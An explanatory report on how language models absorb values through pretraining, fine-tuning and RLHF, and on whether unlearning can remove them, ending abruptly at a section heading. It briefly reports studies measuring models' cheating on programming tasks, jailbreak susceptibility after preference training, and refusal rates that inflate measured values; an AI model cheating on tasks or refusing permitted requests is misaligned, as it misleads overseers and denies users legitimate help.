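# How AI models absorb values from training data and human teachers, and whether they can be made to forget

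## How training puts knowledge and values into a model

A large language model is a program that takes some text, such as a question or the start of a sentence, and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies and research institutes build such models by training them on very large collections of writing, from which the models pick up grammar, facts, skills and opinions, along with some passages word for word. Some of this is unwelcome. A person may ask a company to erase their personal data, a publisher may object to the use of its books, and a developer may find that a model leans to one side on a political question. *Machine unlearning* is the name for methods that remove the effect of chosen training data, or some unwanted content, from a model. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) counted 810 papers on the subject up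 to early December 2024, more than half of them from that year. They also warn that deleting something from a model is unlike deleting a row from a database. This difference comes from how training works.

### Weights and the gradient step

A model consists of a fixed design and a long list of numbers, its weights. The weights determine how the model turns input into predictions, and training changes them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, built by the Allen Institute for AI. The institute has published all of their training data, so researchers can study these models more closely than most.

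Take the training sentence "Cities should ban cars." The model reads it as a row of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it receives the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

Suppose the model gives "smoking" a probability of 0.30 and "cars" a probability of 0.05 after "Cities should ban", and the text continues with "cars". The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, which here is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. A perfect prediction would have a loss of zero.

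Calculus then supplies a slope for every weight, which tells how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. A gradient step moves each weight a little way against its slope:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. After one step on this sentence, "cars" might have a probability of 0.06 and the loss might be 2.8. The change in each token's score depends on the gap between its predicted probability and the correct value, which is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others. The gap for "cars" is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, so its score rises, while the gap for "smoking" is +0.30, so its score falls. A sentence that the model already predicts almost perfectly therefore barely changes the weights.

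Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, analyses how such a step changes the model's predictions on *other* examples. In this analysis, the effect depends on the size of the gap and on how similarly the network processes the two examples. A step on "Cities should ban cars" will probably also raise the chance that the model writes "Towns ought to ban cars", and may slightly shift its answer about parking fees. This is how models generalise, and why a sentence can affect answers that never quote it.

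### Why no weight holds the record of a source

Training on one example adjusts nearly every weight in the network. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) studied models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights during a late stage of training and found a non-zero gradient for about 99% of the weights at each step. Most of the resulting changes were tiny. Models usually compute with rounded copies of their weights, and rounding removes changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size, so about 99% of the rounded weights did not change in a given step. The unrounded master copy keeps the small changes, which add up over later steps until the rounded value changes too, so every example that contributed to them is partly responsible for the new value.

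Many examples nudge each weight. Training usually combines a batch of texts and moves the weights once for all of them. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores an example by how far its share of that step carries the weights towards a reference set of weights. Part of the score comes from multiplying the example's nudge with the nudge of every other example in the batch. An example's measured influence therefore depends partly on the rest of its batch, and the same sentence gets a lower score among texts that push the same way than among unrelated ones.

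The order of the training data also matters. Each step adjusts the weights left by the earlier steps, so the effect of an essay used in the last week of training depends on all the data that came before it. To remove one author's influence exactly, a developer would have to know what every later step would have been without that author's work, and in general the only way to find out is to run the training again without it.

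### The stages of training

*Pretraining* comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in text drawn mostly from the web. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way, then on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material and another 50 or 100 billion meant to teach it to handle long documents. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant.

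*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) makes it one. Developers collect questions with example answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. The loss is the same as before, except that it usually counts only the answer's tokens. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports this setting for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

In *preference optimisation*, the training data consist of pairs of answers to the same question, labelled to show which is better. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Developers can do this directly, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), or through a reward model, which learns from the comparisons to score answers. The comparisons sometimes reflect human preferences, but for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step, Ettinger and colleagues had a strong model write the preferred answers and a much weaker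 one write the rejected answers, relying on the difference in ability to make the preferred answers better. They then added a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Programs checked the mathematics and code, and another language model scored open-ended conversation.

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can happen within any of these stages, even without anyone planning it. For example, WildChat, a popular fine-tuning dataset, consists of real users' conversations with a chatbot. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that models fine-tuned on it became markedly more neutral on contested topics. They think this is probably because the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, tended to answer neutrally.

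The later stages use far less data, and some of them change fewer weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after each stage. SFT left 6–15% of the weights unchanged, while preference optimisation and reinforcement learning left 68.5–96% unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test better suited to rounded numbers and found 0.6–18.8% unchanged after SFT and 36–92% after reinforcement learning, so the contrast holds but the exact figures depend on the method of counting. Researchers disagree about why preference optimisation and reinforcement learning leave so many weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues point to the training text, which in these two methods is close to what the model would have written anyway. Miahi and Belilovsky point to small learning rates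 combined with rounding, which would mean that many of the "unchanged" weights have moved by amounts too small to show.

The evidence suggests that a late stage of training affects the whole model rather than one separate part. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, the changes were spread almost evenly through the network. Even in the sparsest case they report, training changed 4% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model, or about 280 million.

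### Measuring a value

A value, in a model, is a stable tendency to favour one side on questions that call for judgment. This definition describes the model's answers and leaves open whether the model believes anything. For example, "What is the current immigration rate?" has a factual answer, while "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" calls for judgment. A model can support stopping immigration, oppose it or stay neutral.

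Bhatia and colleagues turn this into a number. For a topic T they put a set of questions to the model, estimate for each answer the probability that it supports, stays neutral or opposes, and take the average:

v(T) = average of [p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose)]

A result of [0.60, 0.30, 0.10] on immigration would mean that the model mostly speaks in favour of it. The test has 550 questions on 11 topics, with five answers to each question. GPT-4o judges the stance of every answer. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time. The test can detect large shifts. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-weight Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share on immigration by 0.38. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed the neutral share but raised support by 0.15.

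A model's answer can also change with the wording of the question, and a tendency that disappears when the question is paraphrased is hardly a value. To account for this, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 239 political statements from European voting-advice websites, with 72 versions of each statement and 30 sampled answers to each version. Its scale runs from −1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support), and a score near zero means the model's answers are split between the two. Bhatia and colleagues' measure distinguishes split answers from neutral ones. A model that supports half the time and opposes half the time scores [0.5, 0, 0.5], while one that always declines to take sides scores [0, 1, 0]. Anyone trying to make a model "neutral" has to specify which of these they want.

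### Three targets of removal

Making a model forget can mean removing a piece of knowledge or a skill, a value, or the influence of particular data. People often treat these three goals as one.

Suppose an essayist has written forty essays in favour of banning cars from city centres, and now wants them removed from a model that was trained on them. The developer deletes all forty and retrains the model from scratch. The essays can't influence the new model, because it wasn't trained on them. But it can still name cities that have closed their centres to traffic, because newspapers reported the closures. Its answers probably still favour a ban, because thousands of other people have argued for one.

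This is plausible given how much political text the training data contains. In a sample of 473,837 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data, Ceron and colleagues classified 18,196 as left-leaning and 10,260 as right-leaning. Only some of these will discuss cars or the environment, but the sample is a small fraction of the full data. Across eight policy issues, the stances of the training documents correlated strongly with those of the models (r = 0.88), and the correlation was already present in most base models. Eight issues are few, and a correlation cannot prove that the documents caused the models' stances. Still, if a value comes from the general balance of the training text, forty essays will hardly change it.

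Knowledge is just as hard to trace to a particular training file. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model trained on one sentence saying that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and another saying that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though neither sentence says so. They also cite CommonCanvas, an image model that can produce pictures of Mickey Mouse even though its training data included none of the copyrighted images and showed him only in personal photographs.

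A model can learn to reproduce a passage word for word even when that passage has been deleted from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models and identified 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly from the first half. They deleted those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments had remained in the data, and some passages, such as sequences of numbers, were easy to guess. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the figure to about 1%. Developers can therefore remove wording by deleting data if they delete the copies as well as the original.

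A model can also stop expressing an opinion without forgetting the text it learned the opinion from. If a developer trained the model to answer neutrally about cars, the forty essays would still influence its weights, and the model might still reproduce them word for word when prompted with an opening line. The opinion itself might only be suppressed, meaning that the weights still hold it but the answers no longer show it.

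### The forget set, the retain set and the clean model

In unlearning research, the *forget set* contains examples of what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains examples of what it should keep. In the simplest case, the forget set is the forty essays and the retain set is all the other training data. The *clean model* is the model that would result from training from scratch on only the retain set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the aim of unlearning as finding a model whose output distribution p is as close as possible to the clean model's distribution p*. This aim covers both forgetting and retaining, since a model that lost the essays along with half its French would also be far from p*.

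Evaluators seldom have the clean model to compare against. Training the 32-billion-weight reasoning version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Building the base model, which a developer would have to repeat first, took 47 of those days. An outside auditor usually lacks the training data as well. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the clean model generally cannot serve as a direct reference for large models, and that evaluators have to test separately whether the unwanted content is gone and whether everything else remains.

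Before removing a piece of knowledge or a value, a developer also has to decide what belongs in the forget set. According to Qiu and colleagues, the usual approach is to gather or generate texts related to the target and treat those as the data to forget. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show how arbitrary the boundary can be. Removing the copyrighted images leaves photographs of people in costume, while removing everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue takes out far more than intended. Values add a further difficulty. If a developer deleted every text in favour of banning cars, the remaining texts on the question would come from opponents of a ban and people with no view, and the clean model might well lean against a ban. The developer therefore also has to state what balance of support, neutrality and opposition the model should end up with.

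## How the judgments of many raters become one preference

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, but preference optimisation combines their judgments into one tendency in a single model. It is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) when people supply the comparisons and the training uses a reward model. The model's preference can end up much stronger than the raters' own, or be one that most of them reject.

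### The raters and their instructions

According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, professional raters produce the comparisons for the most popular models. A developer usually buys the data from a company that hires and manages the raters. The two agree on written instructions, often a long document of priorities and corner cases, and the ratings then arrive in weekly batches. A smaller contract costs about $500,000.

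In a typical task, a rater reads a prompt with two answers and marks a preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often keep only which answer the rater preferred, so a rater who slightly prefers A and one who finds B appalling contribute the same label. The preferred answer may also be bad, since it only has to be better than the other one.

Early projects differed in how much freedom they gave raters. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, relied on a small pool of contractors. Coyne (2026) quotes its developers in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, and agreement below 75% counted against an applicant. That year, researchers at Anthropic let raters decide for themselves what "helpful"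 and "harmless" meant. The resulting dataset, HH-RLHF, is still widely used. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that HH-RLHF's raters disagree with one another about 37% of the time.

Some of this disagreement is between demographic groups. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. So a developer who hires different raters will get different labels, even with the same prompts and instructions.

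### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model's score for an answer is called the reward, r. The reward model usually starts from a pretrained model and brings some of that model's leanings with it. Training fits the rewards with the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

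The loss is again the negative logarithm of a probability, here the one that the formula gave to the rater's choice.

Suppose the question is whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Answer A supports a ban, answer B opposes it, and 60% of raters prefer A. If both answers have the same reward, the formula predicts an even split and the average loss is 0.693. A reward gap of 0.405 in favour of A predicts a 60% win rate and lowers the loss to 0.673. A gap of 2 predicts 88%, and the loss rises to 0.927, because the formula now gives the choices of the other 40% a very low probability. The best gap is the one that reproduces the raters' split:

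r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

Only the gap matters, and adding 10 to both rewards would change nothing.

So far the training has preserved the size of the majority but lost the reason for the split. The gap would be the same whether six raters in ten firmly supported a ban or every rater was unsure and chose A 60% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the standard method treats conflicting judgments as noisy readings of one shared opinion. This may be reasonable for a question of fact, but for the car ban it means that the training treats 40% of the raters as if they had made a mistake.

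### How tuning enlarges a majority

The next step is to tune the language model so that it writes answers with high rewards. If the reward were the only goal, the best policy would be to give the winning answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) illustrates this with a split of 51% to 49%, where the model would drop the minority's answer entirely. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

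maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for it, and E[r(y)] is the average reward of the tuned model's answers. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over those answers. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

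At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another no longer helps. This requires r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be equal for all answers, which gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, tuning multiplies the model's starting odds of A against B by (0.6/0.4) to the power 1/β. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time. With β = 1, the new odds are 1.5 to 1, so the tuned model picks A 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model picks A 98% of the time.

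| Raters who prefer A | Tuned model picks A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum and colleagues, who derived this result. DPO, which skips the reward model, has the same ideal solution. The outcome also depends on the starting model. If it gave answer A only 10% of the time, tuning with β = 0.1 would raise A to about 87% instead of 98%.

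These figures describe an ideal case in which the reward model has learned the exact gap and the tuning has reached its best solution. Real training achieves neither. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also cautions that the best solution is not always more one-sided than people's own answers. That depends on the rewards, the starting model and the human answers used for comparison.

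Amplification can be useful. If 40% of raters chose a wrong answer to a sum because they were careless, the developer wants the model to give the majority's answer nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues suspect that much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF is noise of this kind. For disagreement that isn't noise, they split the penalty into two parts, one that rewards varied answers and one that keeps the model close to its starting point. With the right setting, an answer preferred by 60% of raters makes up 60% of the model's answers, weighted by how likely the starting model was to give each answer. In their experiments, settings between this one and the standard one worked best, because the answers got worse as they became more varied.

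### Three answers and the Borda count

With more than two answers, the merged preference can also reverse. Let A be a full ban on cars, B a ban only at weekends, and C no ban. Suppose 60% of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer beats each of the others.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full ban) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
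| B (weekend ban) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C (no ban) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers the full ban to either alternative, but the weekend ban has the highest sum. Voting theorists call this kind of sum the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda counts if raters compare all pairs equally often and the reward model can give each answer any score. In the proof, when the loss is at its minimum, the win rates the formula predicts for each answer have the same sum as the win rates from the raters. The predicted sum rises with the answer's reward, so an answer with a larger sum must have a larger reward.

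In the example, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that raters will prefer B to A 58% of the time, although 60% of them preferred A. Tuning enlarges this error. With β = 0.1, a language model that starts out equally likely to recommend each option would end up recommending B, the weekend ban, about 95% of the time.

Whether this outcome is bad is debatable. Nobody ranks the weekend ban last, while 40% of the raters rank the full ban last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over answers backed by a narrower majority. Critics object that this rewards blandness. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a smaller example that it calls counterintuitive, in which three out of five people name blue as their favourite colour but the Borda count picks red.

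Other properties are harder to defend. If nobody had offered answer C, A would have come first, so including an answer that hardly anyone wants changes which of the other two wins. Adding a paraphrase of C would extend B's lead, because B beats every version of C. This matters in practice because language models generate the candidate answers and often produce the same one in several wordings. Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% had pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, the sums would have been 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and their favourite would have won.

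The count also leaves out how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions advice service whose customers are mostly well off. Most customers prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the model learns to mention it less. Poorer students may then miss out on money they need for college, while the majority gains a little convenience.

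Merging the labels differently gives a different winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. In the example, A then wins both of its contests and comes first. This vote discards the size of the majority, because the reward model receives the same label for a 60% win as for a unanimous one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. The voting rule that training applies therefore depends on details of data collection that few developers disclose. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

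### What the ratings contain

This arithmetic assumes that a rating expresses a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on two datasets in which the same person had rated similar or identical material more than once. In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. One rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the second, *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

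Such lapses were common. The median PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart for 56% of the similar pairs they had rated, and the median PluriHarms rater did so for 37%. The researchers also examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored exactly the same exchange differently. They attributed 25 to the rater having no opinion, mostly on greetings and simple facts. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, and the researchers attributed none of those to a lack of opinion. People may have unsettled views on such questions, but four cases are too few to show it.

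Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistent raters affect the merged result. They measured how much each PluriHarms rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of the same person's scores. The more consistent half of the raters judged the prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Their detailed results show that the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only consistent raters voted and for 11 (7%) when only inconsistent raters did, so the 18.6% may combine the two.

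Even 11% is a large change for a step that looks like routine cleaning. It shifts the labels towards stricter judgments, which may not be more accurate. Prompts on one theme differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who carefully distinguishes between them will show more variation than one who marks them all as dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. As a check, they suggest showing each rater about 5% of the items twice, which they estimate would add $250 to a $5,000 job.

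Other researchers have asked which values the ratings favour. In *Value Imprint*, an early audit, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF by the main value in each. This was information seeking in 37% of examples, knowledge in 31%, and justice and rights in only 3%. They pooled the answers raters chose with those they rejected, so the results reflect what the conversations were about more than what the raters wanted.

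Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, convert each of the two answers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such data down into a few recurring patterns, then finds 32 typical differences per dataset, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model describes each difference in words, for example "uses emojis", and a regression estimates how much each one raises or lowers an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. These differences explain much, but not all, of what a reward model learns. They predict the raters' choices with a score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a full reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

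Across seven datasets, the same feature of an answer often made raters prefer it in one dataset and reject it in another. In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were harmful. The HH-RLHF raters disliked answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains a model on contradictory preferences.

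Some apparent values are accidents of the data. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 points, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those conversations. A reward model could still learn to score answers lower for mentioning sustainability, even on questions where it matters.

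With readable features, a developer can find the examples behind such a tendency and change them. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena, and it picked the safe answer out of four 8.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. After they reversed the labels of the 1,000 examples that most clearly showed the dislike of refusals, the figure rose to 46.2%, and the model's other scores hardly changed.

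### What the raters are for

Reversing 1,000 labels means overruling the people who gave them. Whether a developer may do that depends on why it asked them, and Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have. They can *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can supply *evidence* about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold *authority*, meaning that their verdict counts because they represent the public, even if the designers disagree with it. Each role calls for different raters and changes what a 60–40 split among them means.

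| Role of the raters | Suitable raters | What a 60:40 split means |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Some raters misjudged what the designers want, and the designers may overrule them |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Some raters are wrong, and a majority vote may be a fair estimate |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | The split is itself the finding, so the developer should keep the percentages |
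| Authority | A random or representative sample | The public is divided, and the developer needs a fair rule for deciding |

On this account, majority labels and a low β suit questions of fact, where they reduce error, but they misreport a community's views because they turn 60% into 98%. Screening raters by how well they agree with the designers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, makes sense if the raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, but raters chosen this way can't be said to represent the public. Similarly, the filter that Ghafouri and colleagues tested might improve evidence about a fact, but if the raters are meant to represent a community, it would exclude the more permissive members.

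Coyne finds that developers often mix the roles without noticing. InstructGPT's raters were asked to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but their instructions did not specify whose standard to use. Some raters may have applied company policy and others their own views, in which case the labels would mix answers to different questions. A company that selects and corrects the raters itself can also claim that its model reflects the public's values, which shifts responsibility onto people who had little control.

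Coyne's remedy is to collect ratings separately for each quality. Experts could judge whether a medicine's dosage is correct, the designers could decide on tone, and a representative group could decide how the model should handle political controversy, such as a car ban. Paid raters from a vendor would hardly qualify as a representative group, since they weren't chosen to represent anyone. Even with a properly drawn group, the developer would have to decide how to count its votes. Majority rule is the usual starting point, but some philosophers doubt that it is fair to a minority that loses every time.

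### Modelling raters separately

A developer can delay merging the judgments into a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affects the judgment. They tried this on HH-RLHF, where some comparisons asked for the more helpful answer and others for the more harmless one. The ranges were wider where the two aims conflicted. When the researchers favoured answers that were still acceptable at the low end of their range, the reward model became much less likely to prefer answers that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

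Another method, jury learning, predicts how each individual rater would judge an answer. The developer then openly decides which groups should sit on the "jury" and in what proportions, a choice that is otherwise hidden. *PluriHarms* offers some support for modelling people individually, since personalised methods predicted its raters' judgments of harm significantly better.

Keeping the ratings separate can also change the finished model. Ali and colleagues tuned seven models to be less toxic, once on every individual rating and once on majority votes. Using every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using majority votes. Part of this advantage may come from having more data, since the 1,761 answers had 5,475 individual ratings. Models tuned on ratings from different social groups also differed in behavior by 3 to 5 percentage points.

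Modelling raters separately requires a dataset that records who gave each rating and includes enough ratings from each person to learn from. The gains can be small. Movva and colleagues adjusted a single feature, the choice between paragraphs and bullet points, to each rater's taste. With 16 conversations per person, this improved predictions by about 1%. They chose a harmless feature because a model that adapts to each user's politics could trap people in echo chambers.

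A social group's ratings are a poor substitute for an individual's. Within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. A model tuned on the ratings of women or of conservatives would therefore misrepresent many women and many conservatives. A model tuned to one person will learn any inconsistencies in that person's ratings. When a single model must give everyone the same answer about the car ban, someone still has to decide how much weight each rater gets.

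### Written principles in place of raters

A language model can also compare answers. In *Constitutional AI*, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model judges which of two answers fits them better. Developers can then train on these labels as they would on human ones, with the same formula and penalty. According to Coyne, early studies found that AI feedback performs about as well as human feedback, or better, on standard tests, and it costs much less.

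The main change is that the disagreement moves from the labels to the drafting of the principles. If a model applies a principle in a way that favours the car ban, it may choose answer A every time, and its labels would then contain no trace of the 40% who object. With such one-sided labels, the reward gap can grow without limit, because a larger gap always lowers the loss a little further. Halpern and colleagues observe that a list of principles is itself the product of merging people's preferences, and that someone must still decide what to do when two principles conflict.

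Coyne sees two sources of judgment in this method. The principles extend the views of whoever wrote them, and the judging model interprets words like "harmful" based on the text it was trained on. In a variant called *Collective Constitutional AI*, a group chosen to represent the public picks the principles. This gives the principles a better claim to authority, but the judging model still interprets their wording.

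A developer who wants to change a value can edit a written principle and run the judging model again, which is far quicker than hiring new raters. But a bias in the judging model affects every label, whereas the quirks of individual raters partly cancel out.

Many teams new to RLHF now skip human comparisons and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models, according to Lambert. The reasoning version of Olmo 3, for example, needed no humans to judge its pairs of answers. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest commercial models is unknown. An outsider who finds a political leaning in one of these models cannot tell from the published record whether the leaning came from the raters, a written principle or the model that applied the principle.

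## Finding the training stage and the examples behind a value

A developer who finds that a model favours a car ban may want to know at which stage of training the leaning appeared, and which training examples produced it. The stage is easier to find, because developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and can later put the same questions to each one. But the effects of individual examples mix together in the model's weights, so developers have to estimate what each example contributed.

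### Questioning saved copies of a model

Bhatia and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models on their 550 questions about 11 topics, using checkpoints saved every 100 or 500 steps. They describe each change in a stance with two numbers. *Drift magnitude* is the difference in the stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage. *Drift time* is the share of the stage's steps it takes for that probability to come within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value.

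The values shifted early in SFT. For the Llama model whose neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38, the drift time was 0.09, or 9% of the training steps. Training made three passes through the WildChat conversations, so this was about a quarter of one pass. The researchers also picked out the training conversations that resembled their test questions and classified the stance of each. Among these, 72.3% of the WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive, which matches the shifts in the models. The same base models were trained on both datasets, so the difference must come from the data, although nobody built either dataset to teach opinions.

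The researchers then ran preference optimisation on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, two widely used sets of comparisons. They tried DPO, its variant SimPO, and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning method for training against a reward model. They report "minimal to no value drift", which is a little too strong given their own figures. On UltraFeedback, the supportive share on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Most of the other shifts they list were 0.13 or less.

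Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets express much the same values and differ mainly in length, tone and style. To test this, they had a language model answer each of 9,453 prompts twice, once for and once against a position, and trained models to prefer one side. With DPO, support for immigration rose by 0.53 when the preferred answers were supportive, but the model moved only part of the way toward opposition when they were opposed. With PPO, support barely changed either way, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. So a weak contrast in the data can explain why DPO usually barely changes values, while PPO at its usual settings may barely change them even when the contrast is strong.

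### When preference optimisation does shift values

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study posted on an online forum, follows the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 through its training. Each of its 43,960 test requests implicitly forces a choice between two of 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor" or "trauma responsiveness". A language model judges which value each answer favours, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns these judgments into a ranking of the values.

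The ranking changed most during the last round of SFT and during DPO, and hardly at all during reinforcement learning. SFT moved values related to safety up, and DPO moved them down again. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect using a different method, with a model becoming easier to jailbreak after training on Olmo's preference data. Bhatia and colleagues' result therefore applies to the datasets they used, and a developer can't assume that another preference dataset will leave values unchanged.

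In this ranking, as in many tests of values, the highest-scoring answers for some values are refusals. For example, a model can show respect for intellectual property by declining to copy a text. A model that refuses more often will therefore seem to have gained a whole group of values at once. Among commercial models, Anthropic's Claude models ranked higher on values with a larger share of refusals, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked lower. In a second test without refusals, safety-related values still tended to move together, though less strongly, so refusal explains part of the pattern but probably not all of it.

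Evidence from commercial models also points to SFT. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The SFT-only versions scored much like the finished models on moral dilemmas, refusing harmful requests and cheating in programming tasks. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because every model in it had both.

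### What the base model brings

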